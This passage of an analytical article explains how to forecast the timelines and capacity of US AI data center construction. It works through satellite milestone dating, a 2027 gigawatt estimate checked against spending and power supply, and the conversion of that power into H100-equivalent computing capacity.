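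Epoch AI judged the Vantage date from the building's appearance, and a state record gave a later one (Epoch AI's *Vantage TX1*). Whether a project finishes on time depends as much on the promised date as on how fast it is built. Microsoft's building opened early even though it was the slowest of the four, and DataOne's opened late despite faster construction.

The smallest building in the table was also one of the slowest. This fits SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which examined 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that large ones finished about as quickly as small ones. The median build took five months less than in earlier years, partly because of standard designs and prefabricated parts. Meta also put computers in large fabric tents while it constructed the permanent buildings, but SynMax left those projects out of its median.

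A sample of finished projects can make construction look faster than it is, because when many projects start at about the same time, the slow ones enter the sample later. SynMax also excluded extreme delays from its median, which makes the typical case clearer but hides the risk of a very long delay.

A reasonable first guess for a single large building is 16 to 24 months from land clearing, though it may well take longer. For a gigawatt campus, Epoch AI uses a median of 2 to 2.5 years, which would have put completion of one 1.2 GW campus in Texas around January 2028. Epoch AI chose the end of 2028 instead, because delays are more likely than early finishes and few campuses have reached that size.

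### From a milestone to a range of dates

The latest visible milestone is the best starting point for a forecast. SynMax publishes milestone dates for a building called DC01 (not the DC01 at Vineland), which its developer had promised for June 30, 2026. The developer cleared the land on September 3, 2025, and the first structures appeared on March 3, 2026.

The promised opening date was therefore less than four months after the first structures, a third of the time Crusoe needed at Abilene. To estimate a realistic range of dates instead, a forecaster needs a typical interval, a fast one and an allowance for start-up.

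SynMax's examples show the typical intervals it uses. In all three cases where structures had appeared, its median date is exactly 413 days after the first structure. In the one case with only cleared land, CLT04, the median date is 639 days after clearing. Abilene's 12 months can serve as the fast case, since Cleanview had measured no faster build. Mount Pleasant's 202 days between complete-looking equipment and operation can serve as an example of a slow start-up.

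| Estimate for DC01 | Calculation | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median, when only clearing was visible | September 3, 2025 + 639 days | June 4, 2027 |
| Median, after first structures | March 3, 2026 + 413 days | April 20, 2027 |
| Fast build | March 3, 2026 + 12 months | March 3, 2027 |
| Median build, slow start-up | April 20, 2027 + 202 days | November 8, 2027 |

The first structures went up about six weeks sooner than usual, so the median estimate of the completion date is also about six weeks earlier. The estimates range from March to November 2027, and even the earliest is eight months after the promised date.

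This range is narrower than the true uncertainty. Half of all projects take longer than the median, and a slow build followed by a slow start-up would push DC01 into 2028. The 413 days may also be too short for a very large building, because they are only seven weeks longer than the fastest build Cleanview has measured. SynMax has tested its own forecasts, but it mostly checked whether it could identify late projects, not how wide its ranges should be.

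The same method can show that a project is ahead of schedule. Another building, CMH-02-2, had its first structures on March 24, 2026, and a promised date of December 31, 2027. Adding 413 days to the March date gives May 11, 2027, more than seven months before the promised date.

Each building on a campus needs its own calculation, since work on the later ones may not have started. The calculation assumes that power will be ready when the building is. At a site like Project Jupiter, where the gas supply is unsettled, the calculation gives only the earliest plausible opening date.

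### What satellites miss

The first of the FAS guide's two case studies shows how useful satellite images can be. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and images from the day before showed disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed that crews had not finished the foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearly complete until around August. FAS notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

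FAS' second case, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, shows how rough power estimates from images can be. One substation looked about the same size as another with a planned capacity of 150 MW, and the utility's later figures confirmed that the two were similar. The cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate, a total of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

Epoch AI estimates the computers' power from cooling equipment with a simple formula:

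IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. An analyst can count the cooling units from above, but their capacity depends on details such as fan speed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, although 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Mount Pleasant for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a building it now puts at 369 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the method doesn't work on them.

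Ordinary images also don't show the racks, network cables and electrical tests inside a building, so the last months before opening are hard to date. Drones with thermal cameras help, but they can visit only a few sites a week. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 meters across, and FAS suggests using such images to watch operating data centers. Satellites could check far more buildings than drones can, though their images wouldn't show whose computers are running or what they are doing.

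How precisely satellite images can date construction depends on how often they are taken. Sentinel-2 passes every few days, though clouds can block its view, and sharper images are less frequent. Epoch AI had only two sharp images of Vineland by July 2026, the first from April, so it relied on other people's evidence for its "early 2026" start date.

Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and adds a planned data center only after construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Smaller data centers are harder to find from above, especially inside existing buildings. Build times from this database are therefore a good guide to how long the next large campus with a well-funded owner will take, but are probably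 too optimistic for a newcomer's first project.

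## Forecasting completed capacity, with a worked example

To forecast national capacity, a forecaster could make an estimate like the one for DC01 for every site and add them up, but only a few data firms have the images to do that. With public figures, a forecaster can instead group projects by stage and assign each group a probability of opening on time. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the work is justifying the probabilities.

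### The procedure

1. Fix the list, the deadline and the unit. Save a dated copy of the list, and decide whether a project counts when construction ends or when its computers start running.
2. Sort the projects by visible progress, such as cleared land or first structures. For a campus, include only the capacity due by the deadline.
3. Give each stage a chance of finishing in time, based on earlier projects at the same stage.
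4. Add late additions, meaning capacity that will open by the deadline but is not on the list for it.
5. Repeat the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic assumptions to get a range.
6. Check the result by a route that does not use the list.

As a formula, with Σ meaning the sum over all stages:

expected capacity = Σ (gigawatts in the stage × chance of finishing by the deadline) + late additions

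A 1 GW site with an 80% chance of completion adds 0.8 GW to the forecast, although it will probably contribute either 1 GW or nothing. The formula therefore works for totals but poorly predicts what any single site will contribute.

Xie and colleagues similarly recommend that grid planners use milestones to separate exploratory inquiries from committed projects and update their forecasts as projects advance. Forecasters with data on individual projects can sort them more finely. SynMax, for instance, adjusts its forecast for how often different types of owner cancel. In BloombergNEF's figures, the type of owner seems to affect a project's timeline most before groundbreaking. Hyperscalers take about 3 years to reach construction and other developers take 5.7, but construction itself then takes 2.3 and 2.7 years, respectively.

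### US capacity due in 2027

IIR expected roughly 37 GW of US data centers to start operating in 2027, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, which summarizes an Inc. article. As of August 4, 2026, developers had not begun to clear land for about 20 GW of that, so work had begun on about 17 GW. This example uses a deadline of December 31, 2027, and treats the gigawatts as whole-site power.

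The percentages in the table are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method.

| | Capacity | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work begun | 17 GW | 70%: 11.9 GW | 80%: 13.6 GW | 90%: 15.3 GW |
| No land cleared | 20 GW | 5%: 1.0 GW | 15%: 3.0 GW | 25%: 5.0 GW |
| Late additions, as a share of the list | – | 10%: 3.7 GW | 20%: 7.4 GW | 30%: 11.1 GW |
| Total | 37 GW listed | 16.6 GW | 24.0 GW | 31.4 GW |

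The central case is 17 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.15 + 37 × 0.20 = 24 GW. Late additions account for half the difference between the low and high totals, but forecasters leave them out more often than any other part.

The split between the two stages is uncertain. SynMax estimated that 39% of the capacity, or about 14 GW, was on uncleared land in mid-August, compared with 20 GW less than two weeks earlier. Developers could hardly have started 6 GW in that time, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a start. If 23 GW has been started and 14 GW has not, the central case rises to about 28 GW.

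### Are the assumptions any good?

The 80% for projects under way is reasonable but slightly generous. All of these projects had cleared at least some land by August 4, 2026, so they will have had at least 17 months by the deadline. Business Report gives a median of about 18 months from clearing to completion, while SynMax's forecasts have used 21. If the median is 21 months, a project needed to clear its land by about April 1, 2026, to have an even chance of finishing by the deadline. Many cleared theirs much earlier. In August 2025, SynMax's *Powering the Future* found development at just under 30% of the projects due in 2027, so a good part of the 17 GW had probably been under way for a year.

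Past results and current forecasts give similar completion rates. Goldman Sachs' historical on-time rate is 72% for all projects due within four quarters, including those that had not started, so projects under way should do better. SynMax expected 14 to 16 GW to open in 2026, or 74% to 84% of the about 19 GW for which land had at least been cleared. But these percentages mostly measure whether construction finishes, and a finished building can still wait for power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that agree to supply a site in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner. An assumption of 75% allows for some of these delays.

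The 15% estimate for uncleared land looks too high. Even a project that cleared its land on August 5 would miss the deadline at the median pace, and most of the group will have started later or not at all. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as one year, which would give developers until the end of 2026 to clear the land. If they do so for 8 of the 20 GW and a quarter of that opens in time, the result is 2 GW, or 10% of the group.

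One reason not to go much lower is that projects that convert existing facilities can look inactive from above until late in the work. SynMax writes that every project, "without exception", begins with visible land clearing, but xAI put its first Colossus data center in an existing warehouse, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note, and Core Scientific converted a Bitcoin mine.

Late additions need the largest correction, because they have two sources and the 20% barely covers both. The first is capacity left over from 2026. IIR listed 21 GW for that year, so if 14 to 16 GW opens, the other 5 to 7 GW will mostly move into 2027. The August list for 2027 included none of it, because a database lists only one opening date for each project. Work has begun on most of this capacity, and perhaps 5 GW will open during 2027.

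The other source is projects missing from the database. In the back-test of the September 2025 list, these supplied 5.3 GW in under ten months, equal to 48% of the list. The same percentage of 37 GW would be 18 GW, more than SynMax expects the whole country to open in 2026. The absolute amount is probably a better guide than the percentage, because IIR has been expanding its database and should now be missing less. SynMax says it monitors more than 90% of US projects. But developers have more time to add projects to the 2027 total than they had in the back-test. Adding 5 GW from this source to the 5 GW left over from 2026 gives 10 GW, or 27% of the 37 GW.

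With these corrections, the calculation becomes

17 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.10 + 10 ≈ 25 GW.

The corrections barely change the central estimate because they nearly cancel out, but 40% of it now comes from capacity that was not on the list. That makes a higher total more plausible. If the back-test results repeated exactly, with half of the list opening on time and additions worth another 48%, the total would be 36 GW. This is above the high case in the table and would require developers to open more than twice as much capacity as SynMax expects in 2026.

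SynMax expects the 2027 total to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts, while others in the industry forecast the high 30s, according to Business Report. The corrected estimate is a little higher than SynMax's, and unlisted projects could easily explain the difference. In July SynMax wrote that 21 GW could open in 2026 only if SynMax was missing projects, and that it saw no evidence of this. But unlisted projects supplied about half of what opened in SynMax's own back-test, though SynMax says it eventually picked up most of them.

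SynMax's July article also described the roughly 35 GW with cleared land as a ceiling for everything that would open from 2025 through 2027. But 14 to 16 GW in 2026 and a figure in the low 20s in 2027 add up to at least 35 GW, without counting 2025. SynMax's current forecast for 2027 must therefore include projects beyond that 35 GW, which either had not cleared land by July or were not being tracked by SynMax then.

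### Checking the total against construction spending

Dividing the money spent on building data centers by the cost of building one gigawatt gives a check on capacity estimates that does not depend on anyone's list of projects.

The forecast has to use spending from the months when the capacity was under construction. If capacity opens evenly through 2027, the average opening date is about July 1. If construction takes 18 months and the money is spent evenly, the midpoint of spending is nine months before opening, or around October 1, 2026. The Census Bureau's annual rate for October, $105.2 billion, is therefore about the right figure to use for capacity due in 2027.

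For the cost, Epoch AI's typical figure without computers is $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $10.8 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* splits hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 about 66% to computing equipment and 34% to facilities. Applied to Epoch AI's full $44 billion per gigawatt, the 34% comes to $15 billion, or about $11.5 billion for whole-site power. CloudBurst's planned campus in Texas works out at $12 billion. The middle figure gives

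$105.2 billion ÷ $11.5 billion per GW ≈ 9 GW.

That is barely a third of the 25 GW estimate, but the estimate isn't necessarily too high, because the same calculation falls just as far short for 2026. The spending rate in October 2025 was about $54 billion, which would pay for less than 5 GW, while SynMax expects 14 to 16 GW to open.

Several problems with the data could contribute to the shortfall. The Census series leaves out land and perhaps many on-site power plants, and it relies heavily on imputed figures. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta suggested US construction at an annual rate of $117 billion to $187 billion in the third quarter, enough for 10 to 16 GW without counting what other companies pay for. Trackers may also count a building's full capacity on the day it opens, before crews have fitted out all its halls. How much each of these matters is unclear,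 and together they would have to explain a threefold gap.

If the missing share is about the same in both years, the growth in spending is still useful:

capacity in 2027 = capacity in 2026 × growth in spending ÷ growth in cost per gigawatt

Spending in October was 1.94 times its level a year earlier. If costs rose by 8%, in line with general construction inputs, SynMax's 14 to 16 GW for 2026 becomes 25 to 29 GW for 2027. But data center costs may have risen much faster. The *September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) puts the average cost per square foot of projects started in 2026 at $818, 57% above the 2025 figure. With that increase, the 2027 estimate falls to 17 to 20 GW.

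The 57% figure is probably too high for this purpose. AI data centers fit more power into each square foot than older ones do, so part of the extra cost buys extra capacity. The true cost increase per gigawatt is likely between the two figures, and the estimate of 25 GW falls within the resulting range of 17 to 29 GW.

This version of the check is less independent than the simple division because it starts from a forecast for 2026. If 21 GW opens that year, as SemiAnalysis expects, the same method gives 26 to 38 GW for 2027. It is better evidence that the 2027 total will exceed the 2026 total, because the cost of a gigawatt would have to almost double in a year for the total to stay flat.

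Guckes and Bell, of the construction data firm ConstructConnect, also report $84.1 billion of data center starts in the first seven months of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Starts record a project's whole value when work begins, so they aren't comparable with the Census figures. A building started in the spring of 2026 would typically open in late 2027 or in 2028, so the figure suggests more growth in completions, but not in which of those years.

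The supply of electricity is a rougher check, and it makes the high case look less likely. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity, so 25 GW of new capacity would need about 17.5 GW of power, and the 31 GW in the high case would need about 22 GW. Unless utilities connect more than 10 GW a year, on-site generation would have to supply the other 7.5 GW in the first case and 12 GW in the second.

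On-site plants may be able to supply the smaller amount. Companies have announced 124 GW of on-site gas generation for data centers, but BloombergNEF could find a target date for only 56% of it. The average wait for generator step-up transformers, which connect large power plants to high-voltage lines, is more than three years, according to Business Report. Developers that chose fuel cells or smaller engines may avoid that wait.

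### Other forecasts and how they have changed

Forecasts for the next few years differ by much more than the range in the worked example. Apart from SynMax and Goldman Sachs, the main ones come from SemiAnalysis, BloombergNEF and Morgan Stanley. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis' most recent figure. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) traces BloombergNEF's revisions, and *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the bank's long-range forecast.

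| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Forecast | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynMax, in Business Report | After August 4, 2026 | US additions in 2027 | Low 20s of GW | – |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US additions in 2027 | 36.3 GW | – |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World additions in 2027 | Over 50 GW | An investor had recently quoted 43 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | June 2026 | US additions in 2030 | 84 GW | – |
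| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US total in 2030 | 118 GW | Up 52% since December 2025 |
| James, on BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US total in 2035 | 194 GW | Up about 2.5 times in 15 months |
| Morgan Stanley, in EconoTimes | November 2026 | World total in 2030, computers' power only | 316 GW | – |

Goldman Sachs calls its 2027 figure of 36.3 GW "scheduled", as it does its 2026 figure, so it is unclear whether the bank has already applied its 50% discount for late projects. If it has, the original schedule was about 73 GW, about twice the capacity on IIR's list. If it hasn't, the bank's real forecast is about 18 GW. The first reading fits the bank's total better, because capacity can reach the projected 95 GW at the end of 2027 only if all 36.3 GW opens. But 36.3 GW is also close to IIR's undiscounted 37 GW, which suggests that the bank may not have applied the discount.

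SemiAnalysis' forecast of 50 GW covers the whole world. In a BloombergNEF scenario based on AI chip sales, the US gets 207 of 325 GW, or 64%. At that share, the US would get about 32 of SemiAnalysis' 50 GW, just above the high case. The main evidence for SemiAnalysis' forecast is satellite pictures of 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due in 2027. Most of the campuses are more than half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. SemiAnalysis also counts slightly under $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed during 2026.

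This is strong evidence against a very low forecast. The investor Brad Gerstner had suggested about 25 GW worldwide, which would mean 16 GW in the US if the US share were the same. He could be right only if the hundreds of other sites that SemiAnalysis counts as in advanced construction added almost nothing, or if many of the 40 campuses were late. The pictures are weaker support for the other half of the 50 GW, which comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells.

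Further ahead, the forecasts differ widely. BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW for 2030 implies that developers will add about 73 GW in five years, starting from Goldman Sachs's count of roughly 45 GW at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects them to add more than 73 GW in 2030 alone. BloombergNEF's forecast would also require a slowdown if the worked example is about right. Adding 15 GW in 2026 and 25 GW in 2027 would bring the US to 85 GW by the end of 2027, leaving 33 GW for the following three years, or 11 GW a year.

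BloombergNEF's upward revisions suggest that it may raise its forecast again. Its forecast for 2035 was about 78 GW in April 2025, 106 GW that December, and 194 GW in July 2026. Xie and colleagues show that the consultancy McKinsey also published three forecasts in 2024, each higher than the last. Forecasters can also lower their forecasts, particularly when someone vets the projects. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM lowered its demand forecast for 2026 to 2030 after it introduced a new check on planned data centers.

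Even current capacity is uncertain. S&P Global puts the grid power supplied to US data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. IIR's baseline was over 56 GW in August 2025. SynMax's *Vulcan Monthly Update* starts from only 37 GW and projects that this could double by the end of 2027. (This 37 GW is already running and is separate from IIR's 37 GW due in 2027.) A forecast of total capacity therefore means little without its starting point, and forecasts of additions are easier to compare.

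Morgan Stanley's newest estimate, made in November, is that about 5 GW of US data center capacity scheduled for 2028 may open in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). AI shares had fallen because investors feared that the midterm elections would slow construction. The bank expects the 5 GW to go ahead on the later schedule and says the big cloud companies are broadly keeping their spending plans. It also recommends several of those companies' shares.

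Readers could confuse this number with a much larger one from Morgan Stanley. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that developers may be short of 32 GW of electricity in 2028, about 34% of what they need. The bank thinks the gap could reach 72 GW in 2029. These figures are the difference between the power developers' plans require and the power available, not forecasts of delay. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, far more than 5 GW will open late.

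### Projects that fail together

The range of 17 to 31 GW may look too wide for a total made up of so many projects. If each project succeeded or failed independently, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. Suppose the 17 GW under way consisted of 100 projects of 170 MW, each with an 80% chance of opening on time. The expected total would be 13.6 GW, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of

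0.17 × √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.7 GW.

The total would almost always be between 12 and 15 GW.

Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a severe shortage that cuts every project's chance of completion to 50%, and that otherwise each project has a 90% chance. The average chance is still 80% and the expected total 13.6 GW. But the likely outcomes are about 8.5 GW with the shortage and 15.3 GW without it, and the standard deviation is about 3 GW, more than four times as large as when project outcomes are independent. The probabilities are invented, but in general, adding projects to the list reduces the uncertainty from independent failures without reducing the uncertainty from a shortage that affects every project.

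Data center projects share many risks of this kind. They wait on the same few manufacturers for transformers and breakers. SynMax thinks the shortage of advanced packaging for AI chips is limiting the whole industry in 2026, and sees a real chance of a supply disruption somewhere in any given year. A large fall in AI investment would affect nearly every project that has not yet ordered its chips, although companies would probably finish most buildings already under construction.

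Political decisions can also affect many projects at once. S&P Global notes that steps like Governor Abbott's audit of Texas projects may temper its own demand forecast. After the midterms, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is five times IIR's whole list for 2027, so most of it must be due later, and a project at risk is still far from canceled. But the estimate shows how much capacity depends on a few state governments. Xie and colleagues also note that large projects cluster around the same substations, so errors in forecasting them don't average out.

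A single company can also move the total. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* defends a plan for capacity equal to 40% of the central estimate for the entire US. If most of that capacity is in the US, SpaceX's success or failure could move the outcome from the middle of the range to near one end.

The low and high cases each change all three assumptions in the same direction because the assumptions share risks. If the errors in the assumptions were independent, they would partly offset one another, and the range would be about 19.5 to 28.5 GW. Some offsetting does occur, because a project that drops out can free transformers and electricians for another, possibly one not on the list. The full range is still safer, and a forecaster who takes the 2027 back-test calculation of 36 GW seriously would extend it upward.

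### Late projects and past forecasts

In the corrected calculation, about 22 GW of IIR's list does not open by the end of 2027. Only part of this should be subtracted from a forecast for 2030. About 4 GW is already under way, and nearly all of that should open eventually. The other 18 GW had no cleared land in August. In 2025 SynMax estimated that 25% to 65% of proposed data centers would never go ahead. At that rate, 5 to 12 GW of the 18 GW would never be built, and 11 to 18 GW of IIR's list would open late. The loss could be smaller, because projects with a 2027 date are probably more advanced than the average proposal.

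A forecaster who moves 11 to 18 GW of late capacity out of 2027 should also add it to 2028 and later years, just as the worked example adds 2026's unfinished capacity to 2027. Similarly, Morgan Stanley's 5 GW of delayed capacity lowers the total at the end of 2028, but if the bank is right about the new dates, the total at the end of 2029 is unchanged.

Few of these forecasters publish how their earlier forecasts turned out, but S&P Global and SynMax are exceptions. In June 2025, S&P Global's research group forecast that US data centers would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of that year. The actual figure was 64.4 GW, so the forecast was 10% too low even though it looked only six months ahead. SynMax's back-test covered completion dates for listed projects, not a national total.

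A forecast for 2027 should therefore be specific enough to score. For example, it could state that the US will add 25 GW of data center capacity in 2027, with a range of 17 to 31 GW, measured as whole-site power in IIR's records of June 30, 2028. The six-month wait allows time for late reports. One result within the range would prove little, but after several years of forecasts, readers could check whether outcomes fall outside the ranges too often and whether the misses are usually in the same direction.

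The first useful check on the forecast will come much sooner, with the 2026 total. If that total is near the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects, little capacity will be left over to open in 2027. But the 75% for projects under way and the allowance for unlisted projects will both look too low, and the spending check will imply a total of 26 GW or more. If the 2026 total is near 15 GW, as SynMax expects, the estimate for 2027 can stay about the same.

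## From gigawatts to computing capacity

The 25 GW forecast for 2027 is for electrical capacity, which doesn't reliably indicate how much computing the new buildings will do. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 26% more power for its computers than the eight Stargate buildings at Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, according to late-November figures from Epoch AI. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, while Oracle uses Nvidia chips at Abilene.

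### The conversion

The calculation takes one line:

computing capacity = site power ÷ overhead × AI share ÷ power per installed chip × performance per chip

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that the overhead, which covers cooling and electrical losses, is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies. The AI share is 100% on a campus like Abilene, but it matters for national totals.

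Running a chip takes much more power than the chip's own rating, because its server also contains processors, memory and networking equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the total is about 1.74 times the chip's rating, so dividing the available power by that rating alone would overestimate the number of chips by 74%.

The last factor compares the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Nvidia usually advertises speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the figure but that most AI work can't use. Comparing a new chip's advertised speed with an H100's speed without sparsity overstates the result by a factor of two. Chip counts can cause a similar error, since a GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. Epoch AI finds that an announcement of 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 B200s rather than 100,000.

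### Abilene, step by step

A forecaster who knew only the announced size of the Abilene campus and the type of chip could estimate its computing capacity using per-chip figures from Meta's Aiken site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 58,300 Nvidia B300s, 129 MW of IT power and 147,000 H100-equivalents at Aiken, or about 2.2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
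| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-site power | Announced by Crusoe | 1,200 MW |
| Power for the computers | 1,200 MW ÷ 1.4 | 857 MW |
| Power for AI | 857 MW × 100% | 857 MW |
| Chips | 857 MW ÷ 2.2 kW | 390,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 390,000 × 2.5 | 975,000 |

Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% more. It uses better information, including Oracle's figure for IT power, which works out to 103 MW per building.

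The close match shows that the steps work, but it isn't independent confirmation, because most of the inputs come from the same organization. The uncertainty is larger than the match suggests. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's whole-site power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW, which gives 1,176 MW for the campus, nearly all of Crusoe's 1.2 GW. The overhead is then 1.43, higher than the typical 1.3, probably because Abilene uses air cooling, which takes more power.

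The chips also take time to install, about three months for Building 1. A forecaster who uses the date construction ends should add that time. If a quarter of 2027's 25 GW is finished between October and December, some 6 GW will contribute little or no computing that year. But if the list already uses the date computers start running, adding three months would count the same delay twice.

In a November 2025 article, Epoch AI expected the Abilene campus to pass 1 GW of whole-site power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings, and the seventh probably did not open until around November 2026. In the same article, Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site had reached about 1.5 million by late November.

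### Converting the 2027 forecast

The AI share is the hardest input to find for a national total. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW of whole-site power at full load. About 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the US, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the same share applies to power, AI chips in the US would need about 22 GW, roughly half of the 45 GW of US data centers running at the end of 2025. The AI share should be higher among new buildings, so this example assumes 75%.

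Dividing 25 GW by an overhead of 1.3 leaves 19 GW for computers, of which about 14 GW would be for AI. Those 14 GW would support 18 million H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of 1.24 million per gigawatt of IT power, or 32 million at the 2.2 million per gigawatt projected for Microsoft's two buildings next door. The choice of chips changes this estimate by almost as much as going from 17 to 31 GW does.

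AI data centers draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so a forecast based on electricity use would underestimate the number of chips.

### Why computing grows faster than power

Vantage's Stargate campus in Shackelford County should reach 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's review *OpenAI Stargate*. It would have 1.7 times the total power of the Abilene site but more than four times the computing capacity, because its chips do more computing per watt. A forecast in gigawatts leaves out this improvement.

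The record sites give a rough rate for the improvement. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest AI data center had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Three months earlier, Epoch AI had found that the record for computing capacity doubled every 7 months. In one month, computing capacity goes through 1/7 of a doubling and power through 1/10. The difference is the part that comes from more computing per watt:

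1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70, or one doubling in about 23 months.

The annual growth rates give the same answer, since computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so computing per watt grew by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43, or 43% a year. If the US adds 15 GW in 2026 and 25 GW in 2027, the power added would rise by 67%, but the computing capacity added would rise by about 140% (1.67 × 1.43 ≈ 2.4).

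The 23-month estimate is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time of power runs from 8 to 13 months, which alone would put the doubling time of computing per watt between 15 and 56 months. The power trend rests on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI also estimates the computing capacity of most sites from their power and the chips that the owner was probably buying, so the ratio between the two trends partly reflects its assumptions about chips.

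Even a precise trend for record sites would not describe the whole stock. Their owners are among the largest buyers of new chips, and a record can only rise, while the stock includes smaller sites and chips that are several years old. The largest sites already differ widely:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
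| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Chip sales, which cover the whole market, have grown more slowly than the record sites. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every 9 months.

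Power at the record-setting sites may also grow more slowly. The three sites that should set power records in 2028 would have only about half the power the trend predicts, though Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. In June, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to return to its trend around the end of 2027, partly because of a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids. On October 30, it cut its projection for that campus by 39%, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, without listing any change in power. It had assumed the campus would use only Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, but now expects about half the chips to be B300s. It also seems to have lowered its performance figure for each Rubin chip.

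H100-equivalents also have limits, because they compare only chips' theoretical peak speeds. An index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips suggests that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Even a forecast in H100-equivalents could therefore underestimate the capacity available to companies that mainly want to run agents.

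### What a year's delay costs

A building that opens a year late loses a year of power, but it may open with better chips. At Abilene's ratio, a building with 100 MW of IT power would hold 124,000 H100-equivalents if it opened on schedule in January 2027. If it opened in January 2028 with 43% more computing per watt, it would hold 177,000. The table assumes that each building starts full and keeps its first chips.

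| By the end of 2029 | On time | A year late | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months of operation | 36 | 24 | −33% |
| Megawatt-months | 3,600 | 2,400 | −33% |
| H100-equivalent-months | 4.5 million | 4.3 million | −5% |
| H100-equivalents in place | 124,000 | 177,000 | +43% |

The delay reduces megawatt-months by a third but computing by only about 5%. By about May 2030, the late building would have caught up. The owner still loses all of the first year's computing, which may be worth far more to an AI company racing its competitors than the same amount in 2029.

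In practice, chips improve in steps. Microsoft's buildings at Abilene should have 78% more computing per watt than the Stargate buildings next to them. With a step that large, the late building in the example would be ahead by the end of 2029. It would lose the full third if it opened with the chips it would have had a year earlier, perhaps because its owner had already bought them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had only recently begun to ship Rubin chips in October 2026, so a building that slips from 2026 into late 2027 has a good chance of getting a newer generation. But new chips can also cause delays, as they did for Core Scientific at Denton.

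The example doesn't apply to the national total, because the late building's better chips come from the same supply as everyone else's. A late building reduces national computing capacity only slightly if chips are scarce, since another building will use the chips it can't, but if powered buildings are scarce, those chips go unused until a building is ready.

### Checking against chip supply

Chips without a powered building compute nothing, and neither does a powered building without chips. The smaller of the two therefore limits the total:

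computing in service = the lesser of (what powered buildings can hold, what chipmakers have delivered)

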